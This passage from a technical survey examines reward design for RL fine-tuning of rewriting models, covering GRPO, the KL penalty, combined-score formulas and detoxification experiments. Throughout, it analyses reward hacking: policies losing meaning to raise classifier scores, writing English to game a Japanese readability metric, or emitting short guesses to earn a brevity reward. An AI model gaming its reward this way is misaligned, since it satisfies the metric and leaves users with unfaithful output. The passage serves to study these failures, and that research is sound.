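GRPO also averages the loss over the words of each rewrite before averaging over the group. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this creates a length bias. Each word of a short rewrite gets a larger update than each word of a long one, which favors short rewrites when the advantage is positive and long ones when it is negative. Favoring short rewrites is a problem because the easiest way to shorten a text is to leave something out, but this effect should be small when the rewrites in a group have similar lengths.

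### When all the rewrites score alike

If every rewrite in a group gets the same reward, the numerator of each advantage is zero, and so is the standard deviation in the denominator. *DSPO* (2025) describes the result as "zero or undefined". Many implementations, including *AgentMath* (2025), add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages exactly zero. The group's rewards then don't affect the policy, whether the rewrites were all excellent or all terrible. Only the penalty for moving away from the reference model, if there is one, still does.

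For rewards that are simply right or wrong, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the size of GRPO's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. With k right answers out of G, this is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5 when half of the eight answers are right, 0.33 when only one is right, and 0 when the group is unanimous, whether all right or all wrong. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. *DAPO* (2025) discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones.

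Rewards for rewriting usually have decimals, so exact ties should be rarer. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), where a model learned to assess image quality, 15.75% of groups had no variation in reward. Discarding and resampling them improved accuracy slightly but took almost twice as many samples and lengthened training by about 40%.

Near-ties are probably a bigger concern for rewriting. Suppose four rewrites score 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Four rewrites that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A gap of 0.01 may only reflect which synonym the similarity metric scores higher, yet GRPO gives it as much weight as a gap of 0.2.

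Liu and colleagues proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", which leaves out the division by length and the division by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean of the group

Now the first group gets advantages between −0.015 and +0.015 and the second between −0.3 and +0.3, so a trivial difference in reward has little effect. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared standard GRPO with Dr. GRPO on school mathematics, using a one-billion-parameter model. Standard GRPO reached an accuracy of 0.526, and two runs of Dr. GRPO reached 0.529 and 0.544, a gain no larger than the difference between the two runs. Training lasted only 80 steps, so the test is weak evidence about longer runs, and mathematics has little to do with finely graded similarity scores.

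Neither version measures whether a group is good or bad overall. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that a poor answer gets a positive advantage whenever it is slightly better than its group's average. If all four library rewrites drop the "not", the best-scoring one still becomes more likely. PPO is less prone to this because its value model is trained on other originals as well. A whole batch of rewrites can therefore count as worse than expected, but only if the rewrites score badly.

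### The KL penalty

Most training for rewriting also includes an explicit cost for moving away from the reference model. The cost uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For an original x and possible rewrites y,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

and training maximises the expected reward minus β times this quantity. The coefficient β sets how strict the penalty is. Ziegenbein and colleagues followed the usual practice with PPO and subtracted β log(π/π_ref) from the reward of each rewrite. In GRPO the penalty is a separate term in the objective. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it at each word as

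π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

which is zero when the two models agree on the word and positive otherwise.

The penalty has long served two purposes. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue book passages in a positive or vividly descriptive style. They asked people to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They also used it to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate.

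Recent work on mathematical reasoning often drops the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues justify this because a rule-based check of an answer stays valid however far the policy moves. A toxicity classifier or similarity score may not stay valid, so their argument doesn't carry over to rewriting.

### What the penalty allows

It is possible to work out exactly which policy the penalised objective favours. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the result, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) writes out the steps. The objective for one original is

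J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = β Σ_y π(y) log [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ]

Now let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible rewrites, and define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This is a proper probability distribution, because dividing by Z makes it add up to 1. Substituting it gives

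J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so the best policy is π\*, the reference model with each rewrite's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). In Bayesian terms, the reference model is the prior and the reward acts as the evidence.

This invented example has three possible outputs: a faithful rewrite, a bland one that loses the writer's point, and a string of gibberish that happens to score well. The last two columns show how the best policy divides probability among these three, ignoring all other rewrites.

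| Output | Reference probability | Reward | Share at β = 0.05 | Share at β = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.9% | 72.8% |
| Bland | 0.05 | 0.9 | 97.1% | 27.2% |
| Gibberish | 0.000000001 | 1.0 | about 1 in 7 million | about 1 in 110 million |

At β = 0.05, the ratio of bland to faithful is

(0.05 / 0.6) × exp((0.9 − 0.6) / 0.05) = 0.083 × 403 ≈ 34

The faithful rewrite is 12 times as likely as the bland one under the reference model, but the bland one is 34 times as likely as the faithful one under the best policy. Gibberish has the highest reward of the three, but its probability remains negligible. At β = 0.2, the faithful rewrite is still about 2.7 times as likely as the bland one, though this is well below the original ratio of 12.

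The bland rewrite scores highest for every β from about 0.006 to 0.12, and gibberish scores highest only below that range. The designer can therefore set β more than ten times lower than the faithful rewrite needs and still see only fluent text.

The penalty protects fluency far better than it protects meaning because it adds up over the words. A gibberish string of ten words, each with a reference probability of 1 in 1,000, has a log probability of about −69. At β = 0.05, a policy that always wrote it would incur a penalty of 3.5, far more than a reward between 0 and 1 could offset. A change of meaning may need only one unlikely word. If the reference model gives "close" a probability of 1 in 20 after "should", a policy that always drops the "not" there incurs a penalty of only 0.15. The penalty protects meaning to the extent that the reference model gives faithful rewrites of this particular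 original a much higher probability than unfaithful ones. If the reference model already tends to shorten and soften what it rewrites, the penalty keeps the policy close to that behavior.

Under GRPO the formula for π\* holds only roughly, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales the reward but not the penalty. The effective coefficient is β times the standard deviation, so in a group whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, a β of 0.5 restrains the policy about as much as 0.05 would without the division. When the rewards in a group are nearly equal, the division therefore magnifies small differences in score and weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

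### Experiments on fluency and drift

Ziegler and colleagues measured the trade-off with a sentiment classifier as the reward. The further they let the policy move from the original model, the higher the reward and the less natural the text. Without any constraint, they say, the policy would produce incoherent continuations. So gibberish that the reference model would never produce can become likely in stages, if each version of the policy produces something slightly odder than the last.

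The best evidence that text can be fluent without keeping the intended meaning comes from a translation game. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had one model translate French into English and a second translate that English into German, and they rewarded the first model only for the quality of the German. The German improved from 16.30 to 24.51 BLEU, while the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Adding a reward for English to which a general language model assigned high probability brought the English back to 21.63. Adding another reward that checked meaning, by matching the English to a picture of the scene, raised it to 23.65.

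Lee and colleagues illustrate the difference with the message "2 elephants and 1 lion", for which a fluency constraint alone would accept "democracy is a political system". Their numbers are less clear-cut. BLEU mixes fluency and meaning, and a language model trained on image captions restored the English to 25.05 BLEU without any pictures, so a well-matched fluency constraint helped more than the check on meaning. Their language model also did not take the French as input, whereas a KL penalty in rewriting uses probabilities that depend on the original text, so it should preserve meaning somewhat better.

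*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) tested penalties based on KL itself, again with a language model that had no access to the source. One version did worse than ordinary training on both the task and the language. A second version did better but still drifted more than the paper's proposed method. The drift can be as small as a single word, as when a model in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) used "tree" to refer to the ground.

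These models were small, and none of them rewrote arguments. For larger language models, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) summarises an earlier comparison of a KL penalty with early stopping. At the same distance from the reference model, models trained with the penalty scored higher on the measured reward than models stopped early, but were no better on the quality the reward was meant to represent.

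## Does it matter whether scores are added, multiplied or used as thresholds?

The formula that combines the scores into one reward determines how much a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

### Sums, products, harmonic means and thresholds

The most common choice is a weighted sum. Yu and colleagues trained their detoxification policy with

R = λ · (probability of being non-toxic) + similarity

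where λ sets how much non-toxicity counts. Ziegenbein and colleagues also weighted appropriateness against similarity when they rewrote arguments. A sum has a fixed exchange rate. At λ = 1, a gain of 0.3 in non-toxicity makes up for a loss of 0.3 in similarity, no matter how little of the meaning is left.

Weights can be misleading because their effect depends on the range of each score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation* (Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran, 2022) uses weights of 2 for style, 1 for content and 0.5 for fluency, chosen by rule of thumb. The style reward runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and the content reward from −1 to 1, so after weighting both run from −1 to 1, even though the weight for style is twice the weight for content.

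A product works in proportions instead:

R = style × similarity

When scores are multiplied and similarity falls by half, the style score has to double to keep the reward the same, which is impossible once style is above 0.5. Multiplying the style score by 2 doubles every reward in the group, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the doubling. To give style more influence, the designer has to raise its score to a power.

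Detoxification researchers often use a product to rank finished systems. The joint score, J, is the average over all test sentences of

style × similarity × fluency

Yu and colleagues trained their policy with a sum of scores but evaluated it with a product, J, so the policy never learned from J itself. In the version of J they report, style and fluency are each 0 or 1, so a rewrite that passes both checks contributes its similarity score and any other rewrite contributes 0. Their best system scored 69.61 on J and the human rewrites scored 65.36. Nearly all of that lead comes from similarity, since the two are within half a point of each other on style and fluency. J is also fairly lenient towards lost meaning, because a fluent, polite sentence with a similarity of 0.15 still contributes 0.15.

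The harmonic mean is another way to penalise imbalance. Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, trained two models together, one for each direction of a style change. The style reward was a classifier's probability, and the content reward was the probability that the reverse model would reconstruct the original. They combined the two as

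R = (1 + β²) / (β²/style + 1/content)

with β = 0.5, which gives content four times the weight of style.

Luo and colleagues' evaluation shows how heavily the harmonic mean penalizes a system that does well on only one measure. One older system just looked up an existing sentence in the target style. On restaurant reviews, it scored 96.0 for style and 2.9 for BLEU overlap with human rewrites. Another system scored 50.2 and 27.9. An ordinary average would put the lookup system ahead, 49.5 to 39.1, but the harmonic mean put it behind, 5.7 to 35.9. Luo and colleagues' own system had the best harmonic mean, 67.1, but it differed from its rivals in many ways besides its reward, so the result doesn't show that the harmonic mean is a better reward.

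A harmonic mean also depends mostly on the smaller score, so the two scores need similar scales. The probability of reconstructing a whole sentence word for word is usually tiny. If an implementation used it as the content score without rescaling, the reward would depend almost entirely on content.

A threshold allows no exchange below a certain point:

R = style if similarity ≥ t, otherwise 0

### The same four rewrites under each formula

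Suppose a policy produces four rewrites of a hostile comment: a near copy, a light edit, a bland version, and one that is polite but unrelated. The scores are invented. In brackets, the first number is the probability of being non-toxic and the second is the similarity. The other figures are GRPO advantages.

| Reward | Near-copy (0.10, 0.95) | Light edit (0.60, 0.85) | Bland (0.98, 0.40) | Unrelated (0.99, 0.15) |
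| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | −1.24 | +1.18 | +0.76 | −0.70 |
| Sum, non-toxicity doubled | −1.68 | +0.28 | +0.95 | +0.45 |
| Harmonic mean, equal weights | −1.15 | +1.28 | +0.65 | −0.78 |
| Product | −1.12 | +1.31 | +0.62 | −0.81 |
| Threshold, similarity ≥ 0.7 | −0.30 | +1.71 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

The plain sum, the harmonic mean and the product all rank the rewrites in the same order, and all three reinforce the bland one. Multiplying only somewhat widens the gap between the light edit and the bland rewrite. The weight matters much more here. When non-toxicity counts double, the bland rewrite gets the largest advantage, and the unrelated text gets a larger one than the light edit.

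The formulas also differ in how much meaning a perfectly non-toxic rewrite can lose and still beat the light edit. Under the plain sum, the rewrite needs a similarity above 0.45. The minimum rises to 0.51 under the product and 0.54 under the harmonic mean. Doubling the weight on non-toxicity in the sum lowers it to 0.05, which allows almost any polite sentence. The threshold requires 0.70.

Including a fluency score would change little in this group. If all four rewrites score about 0.95 for fluency, adding that score raises each reward by about the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes the increase. Multiplying by it scales all four rewards about equally, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scaling. A fluency score can affect the update only when fluency differs between the rewrites.

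### Why the score that varies most dominates a sum

A score influences GRPO's update only through its differences between the rewrites in a group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each score is tied to the advantage. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of score i, σ that of the total reward, and Xᵢ the sum of score i's covariances with the other scores. The covariance of score i with the total is then σᵢ² + Xᵢ, and dividing by both standard deviations gives

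correlation of score i with the advantage = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ σᵢ)

If uncorrelated scores are added with equal weights, each score's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total, σᵢ/σ. Suppose style has a standard deviation of 0.30 and similarity has one of 0.05. The total then has a standard deviation of about 0.304, so the advantage has a correlation of 0.99 with style and only 0.16 with similarity. Similarity would need six times the weight of style to have the same influence. A toxicity classifier that jumps between nearly 0 and nearly 1 could easily dominate a similarity score that stays within a narrow band.

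Style and similarity are usually related, because removing hostility tends to mean changing the text. In the group of four above, their standard deviations are nearly the same, 0.36 and 0.33, but one score falls as the other rises. Under the plain sum, the advantage has a correlation of 0.44 with non-toxicity and 0.02 with similarity, so the update hardly responds to similarity. Doubling the weight of non-toxicity changes these correlations to 0.95 and −0.70. On balance, the update then favours less similar rewrites, even though the reward still contains a positive term for similarity.

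A reward can also vary widely because it is noisy. Ichihara and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem in which the policy chose among 50 options. Three rewards had the same underlying value for each option, plus noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The middle reward also had a tenth of the noisiest one subtracted from it. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. In rewriting, a toxicity classifier that gives erratic scores could likewise slow or prevent learning of the other rewards, because its errors add to its influence.

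Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, doesn't solve this, because the larger differences still make up most of the total. Dr. GRPO had the same problem with the 50 options.

### Putting each score on the same scale

Ichihara and colleagues' remedy, also called MO-GRPO, standardises every score within the group before adding them:

A = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − mean of Rᵢ) / (standard deviation of Rᵢ)

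If the scores are uncorrelated, each now has the same correlation with the advantage, whatever its original scale.

They tested this on translation, which resembles rewriting because the output must be faithful and also have a particular style. The models had about three billion parameters, and the rewards were BLEURT, for accuracy, and an automatic readability score. When Llama 3.2 was trained with ordinary GRPO to translate English into readable Japanese, its readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but its BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the trained model wrote simpler English instead of Japanese, and the Japanese readability formula scored it at 0.99. With MO-GRPO, readability rose only to 0.69, but BLEURT rose to 0.66. GPT-4o-mini chose GRPO's translations over the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, and MO-GRPO's 68.8% of the time.

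Something similar happened with Chinese. The untrained Llama model failed to write Chinese in 14.7% of cases. After training, the failure rate was 68.7% with GRPO, 70.7% with Dr. GRPO and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. The failed outputs were readable but off target, and training had rewarded them.

However, a simple change to the reward worked almost as well. Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for any output that a language detector did not recognise as Chinese. GRPO's failure rate then fell to 1.2%, and its win rate rose to 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Fixed scales estimated in advance from other translation data also prevented the problem. So the main benefit seems to come from having sensible scales, and calculating them group by group is just a convenient way to get them. The evaluation used only automatic judges.

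*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed nearly the same method for a different reason. If one of two rewrites fails both a style check and a similarity check, GRPO produces the same advantages whether the other passes one check or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. GDPO standardises each score separately, so the advantages are twice as large when the other rewrite passes both. It then standardises the totals over the whole batch to keep the updates stable.

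GDPO's gains over GRPO were consistent but modest. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call software tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the required format. Over five runs, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. GRPO without division by the standard deviation produced the correct format 0% of the time.

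Standardising each reward separately would give a fluency score that differs by only 0.01 within a group as much influence as a style score that differs by 0.9. Ichihara and colleagues warn that equal influence is unsuitable when some reward models are less reliable than others, which is true of nearly all reward combinations in rewriting. They also tested MO-GRPO on two directly conflicting rewards, one from a model that tends to prefer long answers and one for matching a reference length, and both scores barely changed. That may be the right outcome when neither score should fall, but a policy that hardly changes will keep its original faults.

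The method also still lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another, because it adds them. In the group of four, the light edit gets +0.62, the bland rewrite gets +0.29, and the other two get −0.45 each, so the bland rewrite still becomes more likely.

### When one score is easier to earn

Even when scores have equal scales, one may be much easier for a policy to raise than another. Liu and colleagues trained reasoning models on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO did. For a model with seven billion parameters, lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how many answers exceeded the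 limit. The number changed clearly only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

Li and colleagues explain this with a small model of the choice between two behaviours. The easy behaviour always earns the secondary score, and with probability η it earns the primary score as well. The hard behaviour also earns both scores with probability η. The rest of the time it earns only the primary score, and only if it succeeds, which happens with probability ρ. If the reward treats the two scores alike, the easy behaviour's lead in expected reward is

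(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (reward for one score − reward for none)

This lead is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. If the scores are simply added, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the lead is 0.09, even though the hard behaviour rarely fails. Li and colleagues prove that idealised GRPO training in this model always ends with the easy behaviour, even if the policy starts out preferring the hard one.

Their experiments with real language models used mathematics problems and short programs. In one, the models earned a primary reward for a correct answer and a secondary reward for a response under 200 tokens. Before training, the smaller model solved 14.0% of the problems in at least one of four attempts, and the larger one solved 7.6%.

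| Reward | Solved, 1.7 billion parameters | Solved, 4 billion parameters | Mean length, larger model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 310 tokens |
| Sum | 13.8% | 22.0% | 9 tokens |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 21.3% | 9 tokens |
| Lower of the two scores | 14.2% | 21.9% | 9 tokens |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1% | 21.7% | 9 tokens |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 45.3% | 58.1% | 175 tokens |

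A nine-token response is just a guess in the right format. Weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity failed even though they strongly favored correctness. When none of eight answers to a hard problem is right, the only rewards in the group are 0 and 0.1. If two of the answers are short, each of those two gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if brevity had a weight of 0.5. The same could happen in rewriting whenever the rewrites in a group have nearly equal similarity scores. Small differences in style would then decide the update, however low the weight on style.

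The failure of the lower-of-two rule also counts against multiplying scores, because when both scores are 0 or 1, the lower score equals the product. This reward gives zero to a wrong short answer, yet it led to the same guessing. A plausible reason is that it also gives zero to a right answer that is too long. The untrained models wrote nearly 500 tokens on average, so most of their correct answers received zero, and the reward went to short guesses that happened to be right.

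Li and colleagues' own method gives credit for the secondary score only when the response also earns the primary one, which they call the anchor:

R = anchor × (1 + λ · other score) / (1 + λ)

Li and colleagues choose the anchor by training briefly on each score alone and taking the one that moves the model least. This picked correctness every time, but rewriting has no comparable score. With λ = 1 and similarity as the anchor, the formula gives the toxic near-copy in the group of four an advantage of +0.44. With non-toxicity as the anchor, the unrelated text gets +0.41 and the light edit +0.35. They acknowledge that their method assumes one score deserves priority, but in rewriting neither similarity nor style is safe as the main goal. The severe collapses in their experiments may also overstate the danger for rewriting, where a good starting model can often satisfy both scores fairly well.

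### Changing the weights during training

A designer can let the weights vary with each output instead of fixing them in advance. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) trained Llama 2 with PPO to continue short prompts in two styles at once, such as negative and informal. For each output, they calculated the gradient of each classifier's loss with respect to the desired style. This gradient is generally large when the classifier's prediction is far from the target. They set each classifier's weight to its gradient's share of the total across classifiers, and made the weight negative if the desired style was missing.

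They compared this with several fixed ways of adding the scores. The table shows the perplexity of 2,000 continuations and how often they were both negative and informal.

| Reward | Both styles present | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of probabilities | 38.5% | 76.6 |
| Sum of raw classifier outputs | 52.7% | 98.9 |
| +1 or −1 for each style, then added | 56.8% | 32.3 |
| Dynamic weights | 60.3% | 31.5 |

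Most of the improvement over the sum of probabilities came from turning each classifier's output into a yes or no. For negative, formal text, the yes-or-no reward did better on formality by about 10 points and the dynamic weights did better on negativity by about 8, so neither method was clearly better. The same classifiers supplied the reward and measured success, so the percentages may be too favourable. However, human raters preferred text from models trained with dynamic weights to text from models trained on raw classifier outputs, for both style and naturalness.

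The task had no original text to preserve, so it could not test whether dynamic weights protect meaning. De Langis and colleagues noticed that training for style changed the model's factual claims when it continued sentences from Wikipedia. Adding a similarity score to their scheme might help, but the weighting depends on a classifier's gradient toward a target label, and similarity has no obvious equivalent.

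### What a threshold costs

Thresholds did best in the worked example and in the mathematics experiments, but one of their drawbacks is that a score has less effect when it counts only after the threshold is met. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, GDPO's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. In rewriting, giving the reward for lower toxicity only to outputs that meet a similarity threshold would probably leave more toxic text in place.

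The threshold also has to be set at the right level. For the four rewrites above, any threshold above 0.40 and up to 0.85 favours the light edit. At 0.40, the bland rewrite also passes and gets the highest reward. At 0.90, only the near-copy passes. It is almost certainly toxic, but it gets an advantage of +1.73 because the other three rewrites get zero reward. A second threshold on style would prevent this, but then no rewrite in the group would earn any reward.

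A single similarity threshold is also unlikely to suit every original. A comment with one swear word can keep nearly all its wording, but one that is mostly insults can't. The human rewrites in Yu and colleagues' test set had an average similarity of 77.33 out of 100, so a threshold of 80 on that measure would probably reject many of them. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth's 2026 system applies thresholds to single edits instead of whole texts.

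If every rewrite in a group falls below the threshold, GRPO learns nothing from their scores, whereas a sum still distinguishes a rewrite that nearly succeeds from one that fails completely. Training with a threshold therefore depends heavily on the starting model, because a weak one might hardly ever earn a reward. The starting model also matters with a sum. When Yu and colleagues skipped the initial training on human rewrites, J fell from 67.61 to 52.73.

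Once a rewrite passes the similarity threshold, preserving more of the meaning earns no extra reward. With a threshold of 0.7, a similarity of 0.71 earns as much as 0.95, so the policy can reduce similarity to get a slightly better style score. A reversal of meaning can therefore go unpenalized. Suppose a rewrite drops a "not" and its similarity falls from 0.95 to 0.81, the average drop that Anschütz and colleagues measured. Its reward would fall by 0.14 under a plain sum but would not change under the threshold.

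## What happened when whole rewrites were rewarded for civility and similarity?

Ziegenbein and colleagues (2024) and Yu and colleagues (2025) both trained a language model using a weighted sum of a style score and a similarity score as the reward. In the 2024 experiment, three of the four models produced rewrites that were far from the original arguments. In the 2025 experiment, toxicity fell with almost no loss of similarity. The experiments used different tasks, starting models and algorithms, so comparing them narrows down the possible causes of the different results but can't isolate one.

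### Four weightings for inappropriate arguments

Ziegenbein and colleagues had no example rewrites to train on, so they needed a model that could already do a passable job from a prompt. They tried four models with six to seven billion parameters and chose LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model, after fine-tuning it to follow general instructions. They prompted it to make the argument more appropriate with only minimal changes, and kept this prompt throughout the later training.

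For that training they took 35,537 arguments from online debates that their classifiers had labelled inappropriate. PPO ran for 25,000 steps and 3.2 million rewrites, about 90 per argument. The reward was

reward = w · appropriateness + (1 − w) · similarity

where appropriateness came from a classifier and similarity was a rescaled BERTScore. They trained one model for each of four values of w: 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.

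The paper is inconsistent about this weight. Its formula applies the weight, α, to similarity, but the paper describes the model with α = 1 as trained on appropriateness alone. The results fit that description, so w here is the weight on appropriateness.

The test set had 225 inappropriate arguments, and five freelance writers rewrote 45 each for comparison. In the table, the flip rate is the share of arguments that a classifier rated inappropriate before the rewrite and appropriate after it. "Wording kept" measures word-by-word edit similarity, and an unchanged copy scores 1.

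| Rewriter | Flip rate | Similarity | Wording kept | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged original | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 98.0 |
| LLaMA before PPO | 62.1% | 0.620 | 0.394 | 38.1 |
| PPO, w = 0.4 | 37.3% | 0.808 | 0.731 | 44.4 |
| PPO, w = 0.5 | 82.7% | 0.471 | 0.299 | 29.2 |
| PPO, w = 0.6 | 93.3% | 0.359 | 0.114 | 28.5 |
| PPO, w = 1 | 96.0% | 0.253 | 0.048 | 21.3 |
| Human writers | 77.3% | 0.391 | 0.180 | 56.2 |

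When the reward measured only appropriateness, nearly every rewritten argument passed the appropriateness classifier but kept almost none of the original wording, even though the prompt still asked for minimal changes. Perplexity fell by almost half although the reward had no fluency term, probably because calm, general prose satisfies the classifier and is also the most predictable kind.

A rewrite can keep the meaning and still get a low similarity score. The human writers' rewrites scored only 0.391, because some of these arguments need heavy rewriting. But the model with w = 0.6 scored almost the same, so the score can't show whether a heavy rewrite kept the meaning.

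The flip rates may also be too high. The evaluation used five classifiers trained on different splits of the same annotated arguments, and one of the five had also supplied the reward. Any errors the five share would inflate the flip rate of every trained model.

A smaller problem is that the figures for LLaMA before PPO probably come from a different set of arguments than the other figures. They are identical to those in the paper's earlier comparison of starting models, where the unchanged originals had a perplexity of 122.1 instead of 98.0. Also, no whole number of arguments out of 225 gives 62.1%. A different set of arguments could not explain a fall in similarity as large as that from 0.620 to 0.253, but it might explain small differences from the starting model.

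### Why a small change of weight had a large effect

Lowering the weight on appropriateness from 0.5 to 0.4 changed the policy from rewriting heavily to barely editing. The number of arguments that became appropriate fell from 186 to 84, and similarity to the original rose from 0.471 to 0.808.

A rough calculation shows why a weighted sum can jump like this. Let the flip rate stand in for the average appropriateness score, and ignore the KL penalty. The heavy rewriter from w = 0.5 then earns

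0.827w + 0.471(1 − w)

and the light editor from w = 0.4 earns

0.373w + 0.808(1 − w)

At w = 0.5, the heavy rewriter gets a higher reward than the light editor (0.649 versus 0.591). At w = 0.4, the light editor gets the higher reward (0.634 versus 0.613). Both get 0.623 at about w = 0.43. LLaMA before PPO, which edits more than the light editor but less than the heavy rewriter, would get 0.620 at that weight.

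Near the crossing point, three very different ways of rewriting therefore earn almost the same reward, and a slight change of weight determines which earns the most. An intermediate policy would clearly win only if it did better on both scores than a mixture of the two extremes, and LLaMA before PPO does not. There may be no weight that produces, say, 75% appropriate arguments at a similarity of 0.6.

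The KL penalty did little to keep the policy close to the reference model. Ziegenbein and colleagues chose a coefficient of 0.001857 after a search at equal weights. Taken at face value, this means a gain of 0.1 in reward offsets the penalty for making a rewrite about e⁵⁴ times as likely as under the reference model. Their coefficient is 27 times smaller than the 0.05 that was already too weak to protect the faithful output in the invented example with faithful, bland and gibberish outputs. By the same formula, the penalty would not have ruled out gibberish either. The text stayed fluent anyway, probably because the policy learns only from texts it has written and because unintelligible arguments were labelled inappropriate in the classifier's training data.

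### What the rewrites looked like

The paper prints every model's version of five arguments. Five is very few, but because they were selected at random, they show more about the models' ordinary behaviour than a list of the worst cases would.

LLaMA before PPO kept the author's position in all five arguments, while the model trained on appropriateness alone lost it in three. One argument compares ending a pregnancy after rape to cutting off a broken arm. Its rewrite explains that survivors may find therapy helpful and takes no position on abortion. Another author wants George W. Bush, "some dumb Texan", tried for war crimes together with Tony Blair. The rewrite leaves Bush out and recommends justice in each case, "as happened with the German and British leaders". This wrongly implies that Blair has already been punished, when the author was still calling for his trial.

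Including similarity in the reward did not prevent this. A third author argues that a woman pregnant after rape should have the child and give it up for adoption. At w = 0.6, where similarity made up 40% of the reward, the model rewrote this to concede that a fetus is a living organism but conclude that every woman has the right to decide for herself. The same model changed an argument that television is better than books into one that computers are better than television. Both rewrites stay near the original topic, which raises their BERTScore.

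At w = 0.4 the model had the opposite problem and changed too little. It corrected "dozens if cases" to "dozens of cases" in the war-crimes argument but left in the dumb Texan and the call to have both men executed or imprisoned. Ziegenbein and colleagues also ran CoEdIT, an existing text-editing model, without further training. When they instructed it to make the arguments polite, it had a flip rate of 32.0% and a similarity of 0.801. The w = 0.4 model's averages were only slightly better, after about two days of training on four high-end processors.

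### An overall score that favours predictable text

To compare systems with a single number, Ziegenbein and colleagues took the geometric mean of flip rate, similarity and the inverse of perplexity:

overall = (flip rate × similarity / perplexity)^(1/3)

The combined score is (0.960 × 0.253 / 21.26)^(1/3) = 0.225 for the model trained on appropriateness alone and (0.773 × 0.391 / 56.23)^(1/3) = 0.175 for the human writers. Halving the perplexity raises the score as much as doubling the similarity, so a model can make up for lost meaning by writing more predictable sentences.

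The second column below leaves perplexity out and takes the square root of flip rate times similarity.

| Rewriter | With perplexity | Without perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, w = 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.62 |
| PPO, w = 0.6 | 0.227 | 0.58 |
| PPO, w = 1 | 0.225 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA before PPO | 0.216 | 0.62 |
| PPO, w = 0.4 | 0.189 | 0.55 |
| Human writers | 0.175 | 0.55 |

The model that kept the least of the originals scores higher than both the model it started from and the human writers when the score includes perplexity, but it comes last when perplexity is left out. The human writers lose so much in the first column because their prose is less predictable than a language model's, and that is not really a fault.

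The equal-weight model and LLaMA before PPO also have the same score in the second column. PPO therefore mostly made the rewrites more appropriate but less similar to the originals, with little overall gain on the two rewarded qualities. That may still suit a forum where civility matters most, and human readers ranked the rewrites from w = 1 first.

### GRPO on single toxic sentences

Yu and colleagues worked on an easier task. Their data came from ParaDetox, a collection of about 11,000 toxic English sentences with human rewrites, many of which only remove or replace a swear word. The training had two stages:

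1. They drew 20% of the pairs at random, discarded those where the rewrite had a similarity below 0.5 to the original, and trained the model on the remaining 2,011 in the ordinary supervised way.
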